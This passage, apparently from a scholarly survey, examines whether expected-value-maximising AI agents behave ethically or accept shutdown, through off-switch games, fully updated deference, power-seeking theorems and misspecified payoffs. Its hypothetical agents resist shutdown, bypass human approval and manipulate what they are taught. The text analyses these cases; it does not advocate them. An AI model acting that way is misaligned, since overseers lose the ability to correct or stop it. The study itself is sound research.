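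Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's designers. Just as the machine directs its successors towards its own goals, its designers directed it towards theirs, so their intentions help determine what its goal is. It can guess why people want paperclips and conclude that it should make useful ones. Its designers' goals also have no sharp boundary with other people's. The machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

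The backward step is doubtful. Knowing why something made you doesn't commit you to its purposes. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that tended to leave more descendants, and many choose to have no children without being incoherent. A machine that treats its designers' intentions as evidence about its goal will learn from them, but only because its standard for choosing goals already gives those intentions authority. If that standard is coherence alone, the machine could also restore coherence by discarding everyone else's goals and keeping its own.

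Petersen estimates the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Each step of his argument may be plausible, but the whole chain is much less so. Six independent steps that were each 82% likely would also have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also allows that a machine might have a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible from a given alloy in a given shape and size. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal, so the argument would not apply to it.

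## Learning the constraint from people

Petersen's machine had to work out its own goal. Some AI safety researchers have studied a simpler arrangement, in which the agent's payoff is defined as whatever some person wants, and the agent starts out unsure what that is. They hope that an expected-value maximiser in this position has reason to ask before acting and to let people stop it, even though nobody gives it a list of forbidden acts.

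### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering one action. The action is worth U to a person who knows what U is. The robot wants to maximise the person's utility but has only a probability distribution over U. It has the same three options as the assistant in Nayebi's corrigibility theorem:

- Act at once. The expected payoff is E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
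- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person's decision.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it, for a payoff of 0, when U is negative. The expected payoff of deferring is therefore E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

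Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected payoff of 6 − 4 = 2, and deferring has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that the person's veto prevents.

The robot in this game is an expected-value maximiser whose payoff contains no term for obedience. It leaves the switch alone because the person's decision carries information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, the expected payoff from deferring would be a weighted average of the expected payoffs from acting and from switching off, so it could never exceed the higher one.

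As with the competing advisers, any ethics in the result comes from the person.

### When people make mistakes or asking has a cost

The theorem assumes that the person never decides wrongly and that deferring costs nothing. To see how much depends on this, let U be −10 with probability p and +10 otherwise, with p below one half, and let the person make the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Deferring is then worth 10(1 − p)(1 − e) − 10pe, while acting is worth 10(1 − 2p). The first exceeds the second by

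10(p − e).

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if it estimates that it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. If p is 0.4 and e is 0.1, deferring raises the expected value by 3. If asking also reduces the expected value by 1, the robot asks only when p exceeds e by more than 0.1.

As the robot learns more about what the person wants, p falls towards zero. The advantage of deferring to a perfect judge also falls towards zero, and the advantage of deferring to a fallible one becomes negative. In many of the earlier theorems, the agent behaves well in some limit, but here the robot stops deferring as its knowledge approaches the limit.

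Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

σ²s − |μ|c,

where s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides were random. The first is the value of the information in them, which disappears as the variance goes to zero. Sometimes it should disappear. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool knows roughly what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

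Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted deferred more but produced less value. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small rate of human error can be enough to stop an AI from deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected payoff of 40. Deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves nine times in ten and the booking is then worth 45 on average. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, the value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking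 if the error rate is above about 1.2%. Any smaller error rate above zero is also enough in a similar example where Rob starts out more confident that Alice would want the booking.

Errors can occur because Alice misspeaks, Rob mishears her, or she deceives herself about what she wants. Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from listening to her answer and then deciding. With an error rate of 2%, listening is worth 40, slightly more than deferring, but only because Rob would book whatever she said. A robot can therefore value information about people's wishes without giving them any control.

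Neth also objects that the robot might not value information at all. The standard theorem that free information never hurts assumes an expected-value maximiser that is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update badly can rationally refuse free evidence. This objection applies more to realistic agents than to the theorem's ideal maximiser.

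In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a robot that learns a person's utility from the person's choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, and that if communication carries any penalty, it doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational person. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. Uncertainty is necessary for deference to fallible people but not sufficient, since the robot still has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's chance of choosing wrongly.

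In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the same three researchers identify another source of apparent error. A person who has to pick between two options she can't compare may pick differently each time, which looks to the robot like irrationality and gives it less reason to defer. They would therefore let people answer that two options are incomparable. They also propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over every task, so the robot would no longer be an expected-value maximiser.

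### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that deferring to her carries no penalty. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

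| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

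If either party knows everything the other knows, that party can make all the decisions. Garber and colleagues show, however, that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but stops deferring for one type of code when she can see the whole number. Her extra knowledge makes a new division of labour possible, and under the best one the assistant asks her less often. Letting the assistant send a short message beforehand can also reduce deference, but if it can send everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

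In these examples the assistant bypasses the person for her benefit, and she would approve of the policy if she understood it. The behaviour is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the switch, because a misaligned assistant could also act without asking, and an observer could not tell the two assistants apart from that alone.

Private knowledge can also lead to harm. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Retrieving an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the sensor data and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it if asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the outcome,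 so the robot retrieves the item without asking, and the stack falls.

The failure disappears if the operator treats a request from the robot as a sign of danger. The robot then asks only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator stops it. Tong finds that the two can reach this understanding over repeated rounds, as the operator learns from outcomes and from the robot's requests, but the analysis of repeated play is only partial.

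### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this possibility into a general objection.

Suppose an AI has narrowed its payoff down to two candidates, which it considers equally likely, when its programmers reach for the off switch. It believes they know which candidate is right. A compromise between the two would score 50 out of 100 under either. If the AI shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right one less skilfully than it could, but will still score 70. The AI therefore prefers shutting down to compromising.

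But it can also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursue that one for a score of 95. Given this option, a maximiser resists. A more capable AI would learn faster and score higher, so it has a stronger incentive to resist. Even before it finishes learning, the AI has a reason to protect its future ability to act without interference if it can foresee that it will eventually want to.

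One could try to make the AI believe that watching people will teach it nothing more. According to Arbital, this removes the reason for deferring, since the AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour is a guide to the right payoff. If the AI has uncertainty that no observation can resolve, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidate payoffs, as if that average were a fixed payoff.

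Refusing to shut down isn't obviously bad if the AI has learned the right payoff, because it is then doing what people want better than they could themselves. The objection matters if the AI has learned the wrong payoff. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of the colour. The AI asks for their favourite colour, then resists shutdown and makes paperclips in that colour.

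The essay also reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad payoff only if its designers had initially assigned zero probability to every better one. He said that an AI with real doubts will act cautiously and ask permission, and that even continuing to observe is acceptable only if it is harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule people now know how to state would lead the AI to values far from human ones, and that the AI would then resist having the rule corrected.

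Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence will correct. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty protects people only while it lasts. Russell is right that losing it does no damage if the AI's initial candidates for human values include the true ones, or others whose pursuit would give people nearly everything they want. A candidate can be close to the truth about most outcomes and still fail to meet that condition, as Cross and colleagues showed with their example of the colliding trains. The safety of the off-switch game therefore depends on the AI's initial beliefs, which are no easier to get right than a payoff.

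### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Another way to use uncertainty is to have the agent prepare for the worst its evidence allows. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent keeps a countable list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow the agent's actions. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns.

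To choose a policy, the agent takes its models in order of probability until they cover more than a fraction β of its beliefs. It works out each policy's expected reward under each of those models and picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose β is 0.9 and the agent has three models:

| Model | Probability | Reward from a new policy | Reward from a familiar policy |
|---|---|---|---|
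| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 0.6 |

Models A and B together cover 95%, so the agent ignores C. It picks the familiar policy, whose worst case is 0.5, over the new one, whose worst case is 0.2. An expected-value maximiser would pick the new policy, which averages 0.68 against the familiar policy's 0.575. The pessimistic agent is therefore not an expected-value maximiser, although it uses expected values at every step.

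Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one guess about the world and one about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if, under those guesses, the mentor's policy looks better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of consulting the mentor goes to zero.

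Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as some particular catastrophe. The probability that the agent, acting for itself, ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of one special model. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take the true world-model and construct a twin that agrees with it until E happens, then predicts zero reward for ever. The twin's initial probability is w.
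2. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities.
3. The true model is unlikely to lose much ground. The chance that its probability ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c, and the same is true of the twin while E has not happened.
4. The models that the agent ignores have a total probability below 1 − β. As long as the twin's probability is above that, the agent takes the twin into account.
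5. Under the twin, any policy that begins by causing E earns nothing. The agent therefore prefers a policy with a positive worst case or, if there is none, lets the mentor choose.

If w is 0.001, keeping the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.99999. Having the mentor make all the decisions at first can help, because the evidence raises the probability of the true model and of its twin. If w has risen to 0.05 by the time the agent takes over, a β of 0.9995 is enough.

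The designers don't have to know how to describe the catastrophe, which is an advantage over an ethical penalty. The bound also covers the agent's whole lifetime and doesn't weaken as the agent plans better. But the agent's list must contain the true world-model, since the twin is a modified copy of it, and it must also contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain time and memory limits. The theorem covers only events that a program can detect within related limits.

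The result depends largely on rewards being bounded. Because no reward can be lower than 0, no model can predict anything worse than zero reward forever, so no other danger can make causing E look like the lesser evil. The true rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, or the agent might keep handing decisions to the mentor indefinitely.

The agent can improve on its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2, the agent eventually picks the better one more than half the time. But the theorem applies equally to good and bad novelties, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an unprecedented cure. The theorem also doesn't rule out harms that have already happened, such as forging customs forms if the mentor has done so before. The agent also requires far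 too much computation to be practical, except with very simple lists of models.

### An agent with no reason to leave the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent works in episodes, inside a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. It maximises only the reward from the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. Anything the agent could make happen outside would therefore come too late to affect that reward.

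The agent could still mistakenly adopt a world-model that has predicted every reward correctly so far but treats the rewards as depending on something outside the room. It would then have a reason to interfere there. To prevent this, the prior penalises models for the memory they use. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that a model that also simulates the outside world needs more memory than an equally accurate model of the room alone. If the penalty is severe enough, the agent eventually relies only on models that give it no reason to interfere outside, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes.

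The agent also explores by letting a person choose its actions for whole episodes, and does so less often as it learns. It eventually earns at least as much reward as that person would. The guarantee requires a secure room, a list of models that includes a true one, and a correct assumption about memory. It gives no date after which the agent is safe, so it allows harmful behaviour early on, whereas the pessimistic agent's bound applies from the first step. An agent with no goals outside the room can still give the operator harmful advice if the operator rewards it.

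### Bounding the probability of harm

A guardrail could instead leave the agent unchanged and block any act that might be too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a system can bound the probability of harm under the true theory of the world without knowing that theory.

Suppose the system gives each theory a probability and works out how likely each theory makes it that a proposed act will cause harm. For each theory, multiply the two numbers, and call the largest product m. The true theory's product can't exceed m, so the true probability of harm is at most m divided by the current probability of the true theory. Nobody knows that probability, but the third step of the pessimism proof limits how far it can fall. If the true theory started with probability w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk of harm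 never exceeds

m/(δw*).

This bound holds at every time, even if the data depend on the agent's past actions, but it is very conservative. If w* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the system can certify that a risk is below 1% only when m is below 0.000005. The system also has to assume a lower limit on w*, because it can't identify the true theory.

A tighter result holds when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the theories make distinguishable predictions. The true theory then eventually becomes the most probable. From that point on, the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, so its prediction is a safe upper bound. The user can't tell from the theorem when that point has been reached.

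Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and that the system can calculate the probabilities, though this calculation is infeasible for rich sets of theories. Unlike the pessimistic agent, the guardrail also needs someone to define harm.

### When the learner can choose its lesson

All these results assume that what the agent learns is a fact it can't change. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that select their future values as they receive information. Such an agent's present values may give it a reason to influence what it is taught.

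Suppose the freight program assigns a probability of one half to its employer permitting forgery. Honesty is worth 8 either way. Forgery is worth 12 if the employer permits it and −20 if not. The program can ask one of two managers. The first always reports the employer's wishes correctly, and the second always says that forgery is fine.

If the program treats a manager's answer as evidence about what the employer wants, asking the second manager is useless, because the program would still do best to be honest afterwards, for a payoff of 8. Asking the first manager has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, so the program asks the first. But if the designers have made the answer itself determine the payoff, asking the second manager has an expected payoff of 12, because the program will then value forgery at 12 whatever the employer wants. It therefore asks the second manager, whose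 answer is easier to satisfy.

The two cases differ in whether the program can predictably shift its own future values. When it is learning about a fixed fact, its expected probability after asking equals its current probability, whichever manager it asks. When the answer sets the payoff, asking the second manager raises the expected probability of "forgery is fine" from 1/2 to 1.

Armstrong proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values because a compensating reward cancels any gain or loss from the change. Here the program would receive an extra 4 whenever a manager forbids forgery, so it would expect 12 from either manager. It would then have no incentive to choose the lenient manager, but also none to choose the truthful one, so someone else has to make sure that it gets good instruction.

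Treating people's wishes as a fixed fact solves the problem only if those wishes are fixed. An assistant may be able to change what a person wants, and it gains more from serving someone whose wishes are easy to satisfy. Neth notes that Rob might try to alter Alice's preferences for this reason, and that Russell has a similar worry about social media algorithms that maximise engagement.

### How much people would have to teach

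Even an honest learner needs enough information. Nayebi, who proved the corrigibility theorem, has also studied how much communication it takes to agree on many values. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), N parties, both people and machines, must come to agree on M objectives to within an error of ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in some cases any method requires them to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

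M × N² × log(1/ε).

Ten times as many objectives require at least ten times as much communication in these cases, and twice as many parties require four times as much. Greater precision requires comparatively little extra communication, since halving the error adds only a fixed amount for each objective and each pair of parties. More computing power doesn't help, because the bound is on the information the parties have to exchange, however well they reason about it.

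The bound is a worst case and doesn't make agreement impossible. With 1,000 objectives and 100 parties, M × N² is ten million, which is a lot for people who have to answer questions, though little for computers. Parties with similar values or closely related objectives may need much less. Nayebi concludes that designers should have people agree on a small set of important values instead of trying to teach a machine all of them. That would make the learning feasible, but people would have to choose the set first.

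## The case that no general theorem exists

Each positive result so far depends on a particular kind of payoff, a helpful environment or a specially designed agent. Sceptics argue that this is unavoidable because maximising expected value does not by itself favour any conduct over any other.

### Any act can be optimal

For any forbidden act, there is a payoff function that gives an agent 1 for committing it and 0 for doing anything else. An agent that maximises this payoff commits the act, however intelligent it is. If the freight program's payoff were the number of forms it forged, fines would not deter it. An inspection would deter it only if it could stop the program from forging more forms later.

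Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves that for any act in any single decision, infinitely many payoffs make that act better than every alternative, provided that the description of each outcome records what the agent did. Without that condition, some acts can never be better than every alternative. Suppose an agent cares only about which of two prizes it ends up with, and it can take either one or toss a coin to decide. No payoff makes the coin toss better than both other options, because the average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. A designer could therefore rule out some acts by limiting what the payoff can depend on. But this works only for acts that amount to mixtures of other available acts, and few crimes are such mixtures.

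The bad payoffs are also not rare. Suppose we draw each outcome's value independently at random from symmetric distributions with the same average. Gallow shows that an agent with one permitted and one forbidden option is then equally likely to prefer either. With n options, the agent has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one, or at least 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

A theorem that maximisers behave ethically must therefore restrict the payoff, the environment or the agent. Ethical embedding restricts the payoff by adding a weighted ethical term. The threat of losing a licence restricts the environment, but it works only if losing the licence would lower the program's expected payoff. For a theorem to cover every payoff, the environment would have to make forbidden acts impossible. Barrington's filter and Cohen and Hutter's pessimism change the agent, which is then no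 longer an expected-value maximiser.

### Intelligence and good goals

A payoff that rewards forgery is easy to write down, and if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent agent could have it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

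Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true for an expected-value maximiser with a separate payoff function, because if the function is replaced with another, the same planning and calculation serve the new goal. For other designs, the argument begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that is better than any other at maximising whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving a similar agent some goal G and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G effectively. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

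Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal G, a designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to create an intelligent agent with that goal. A human society that spent a million years on the problem would fail too, as would every course of training and every kind of evolutionary pressure. A rich society devoted to G would also be unable to achieve it, since the society would count as an intelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to reconcile with what we know of human nature. History suggests that people can organise themselves very effectively for wicked ends.

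Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, are unconvinced. Since a machine far more intelligent than any human would discover new truths of mathematics and logic, they expect it to discover moral truths too, including that paperclips aren't worth pursuing for their own sake. They point out that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people can reflect on their desires and overcome some of them. They also give little weight to our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. We can imagine a brilliant thinker who rejects evolution, but we would expect a mind that reasons well about everything to accept it.

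Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that intelligence may bring moral understanding without moral motivation. A machine could write the best ethics papers in the world and still have making paperclips as its only goal. It could reconsider that goal but would usually have no reason to, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. People do sometimes revise their deepest aims, but Dung suggests that the machine's goal may be more like a basic drive, such as the drive for food or oxygen, which people don't revise. Alternatively, machines and people may differ in this respect.

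A more careful version of the realist argument adds moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligent machine would know them, internalism seems to guarantee that the machine would be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The realist could reply that such a machine lacks some knowledge and so isn't fully intelligent, but the machine would be no worse at planning.

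According to Dung, refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, gives some evidence against such a link, because the same methods can train a system to maximise nearly any reward very well. Some video-game programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether the broad real-world competence of a superintelligence could also develop under such varied rewards.

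Even if the realists are right, their argument doesn't prove that an expected-value maximiser will adopt ethical constraints. A machine that stopped making paperclips because it saw they were worthless would no longer be maximising its original payoff. The argument would show that very intelligent agents stop maximising bad payoffs, which doesn't imply that an agent still maximising one would behave well.

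### Why most payoffs favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning payoffs. Their model is a finite Markov decision process in which the payoff at each step depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down permanently or stay on and settle in one of two rooms, and is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to distribute payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 among shutdown and the two rooms. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent accepts shutdown in those two and avoids it in the other four.

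The general proof depends on symmetry. If a payoff function makes shutdown strictly best, swapping the values of shutdown and the first room gives a function that makes the first room better than shutdown. Different starting functions give different results, so the functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The same reasoning works whenever relabelling some states turns one set of options into part of a larger set.

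"Most" has a precise and fairly weak meaning here. Turner and colleagues prove that if you shuffle any payoff function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. This alone guarantees only an even split. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove a stronger result for one of the original examples, where the agent can settle in three places besides shutdown. They show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffled functions. They add that perhaps only one payoff function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately in the video game.

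Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the payoff per step that an agent could achieve from it, averaged over many possible payoff functions. If each state's payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such payoffs. But moving to a more powerful state isn't always optimal. In one small environment, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while moving to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

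The discount factor γ determines how widely the results apply. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so later options make no difference to it. Some of the theorems hold for every discount factor, but they require the smaller set of options to match part of the larger one step by step, which few environments allow. As γ approaches 1, the agent's long-run average payoff outweighs what happens on the way, so it is enough to compare the places where the agent could settle.

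Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 per step if it is shut down, or it can spend one step in a corridor with no reward to reach a room that gives 3 per step. With discount factor γ, shutdown is worth 2/(1 − γ) and the room is worth 3γ/(1 − γ), so the agent avoids shutdown when γ is above 2/3. The same patience that made the freight program honest when it had a licence to lose makes this agent harder to switch off.

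These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the agent can settle in 97 states in Dreamland and three elsewhere, Dreamland is the best destination under 97% of the ways of shuffling distinct payoffs among these states.

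If the counting argument is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it undermines the original argument, because the number of states is then a poor guide to what the agent will do. The reply seems right, because shuffling treats the payoffs of different states as unrelated, whereas real goals usually give similar values to similar states.

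Power in this technical sense is also compatible with good conduct, since an agent that wants to save the whales can save more of them if it stays switched on. And an agent does not pursue everything it would find useful. Thorstad points out that someone who could use more money may still refuse to rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

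Gallow examines the broader claim that agents with almost any goals will protect themselves, gather resources and improve their own abilities. Gallow's model, unlike that of Turner and colleagues, lets payoffs depend on the agent's acts as well as their outcomes. If the payoffs are random, an agent making a single choice between resisting shutdown and accepting it is then equally likely to prefer either.

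Gallow finds some weaker biases. If the values of outcomes follow the same normal distribution and the agent has at least three options, it is somewhat more likely to choose an act with more certain results. The expected payoff of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two independent values, so its standard deviation is only about 71% of that of a certain outcome's payoff. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

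The agent is also likely to preserve its goals in many decisions. Suppose it can either keep its goals and then choose between two prizes, or change its goals in a way that commits it to the first prize. It compares the outcome of changing its goals with the better of the two outcomes of keeping them. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its goals two times in three.

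An agent with randomly chosen payoffs tends to favour choices that lead to further choices, but this isn't the same as favouring self-preservation. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of the plans begin with Russian roulette, so an agent that commits to a whole plan at the start will probably play.

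These objections weaken the prediction that most maximisers would seize power. They don't help prove that a maximiser would behave ethically, because an agent equally likely to resist or accept shutdown still resists half the time.

### When the payoff is nearly right

Designers try to choose payoffs that match what people value, and they can test the result. Cross and colleagues ask whether a payoff that passes a strict test can still lead to disaster. They call a payoff catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more power drives the expected true value down to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and type of optimiser. It is partly catastrophic if the expected true value always ends up at or below some level η that is less than the best possible.

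An optimiser in their sense must concentrate probability on states with nearly the highest payoff and bring its expected payoff towards the highest possible. If payoffs had no upper limit, an optimiser could meet the second condition while putting almost all the probability on worthless states and a tiny amount on increasingly valuable ones. The first condition rules this out. All their theorems concern bounded payoffs, for which the two conditions are equivalent.

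In the first of their three models, the world has finitely many states, and the test guarantees that the agent's payoff is exactly right in all but some fraction of them. If people rate m states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, a payoff can be catastrophic only if it is too low in all m perfect states and too high in one of the worst states, which takes m + 1 errors. With 49 perfect states out of 1,000, a test that allows fewer than 50 errors therefore excludes every catastrophic payoff. With no perfect states, as in the railway junction example, a single error is enough for disaster, so the test can't allow any. That is a severe demand in a large world, and even a junction with 20 two-way switches has over a million possible settings.

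The second model represents the world as a point in a continuous space, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true value and the agent's payoff both vary continuously between 0 and 1. The test samples states at random and guarantees that the two differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β, but some catastrophic payoff passes it however small α and β are.

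Suppose, for example, that the true value of each point x between 0 and 1 is x itself, so the worst state is 0. If α is 0.1, the construction goes as follows:

1. Raise every value below 0.05 to 0.05, and lower every value above 0.95 to 0.95. No value changes by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance.
2. Add a narrow spike at x = 0, where the payoff climbs to 1.
3. Add a narrow dip somewhere else, where the payoff falls to 0, so that it still covers the full range.

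The payoff passes if the test samples the line evenly and the spike and dip together cover less than a fraction β of the line. But x = 0, the worst state, is now the only state with a payoff of 1, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser brings it about.

In the third model, the agent cares about everything people care about. Human value and the agent's payoff both rise with each attribute on a list, but the rate at which one attribute trades off against another can differ between them. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that must balance the number of meals served against customer satisfaction. Suppose its budget limits meals m and satisfaction s to a total of 1. If people value 2s + m and the agent maximises s + 2m, it chooses m = 1 and s = 0. That outcome is worth 1 to people, half the maximum of 2.

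A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. When the attributes are bounded, a partly catastrophic payoff of this kind exists exactly when people value some efficient state at η or less. The agent at least ends up at or near an efficient state. Total catastrophe is possible only if there is a state from which every move to another state improves one attribute and worsens another, which Cross and colleagues consider unnatural.

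They prove that dangerous payoffs can pass these tests, not that training is likely to produce them. The spiked payoff is contrived, and they expect the most natural payoffs that pass a strict test to serve people well. To estimate the risk, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each payoff. Training may favour simple functions, but how likely that makes any particular function depends on how one measures simplicity.

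The first two tests limit how often the payoff is wrong, not how wrong it can be. A limit on the largest error gives a much better guarantee. Suppose the agent's payoff g is within e of the true value f in every state. Let x be the state that g ranks highest, and let y be the state that is really best. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − e ≥ g(y) − e ≥ f(y) − 2e,

so even an optimiser of unlimited power gives up at most 2e of true value. The elementary theorem about ethical penalties tolerates small errors for the same reason. But sampling alone can't establish such a limit, because a narrow spike can fit between the samples unless something also restricts how sharply the payoff can change.

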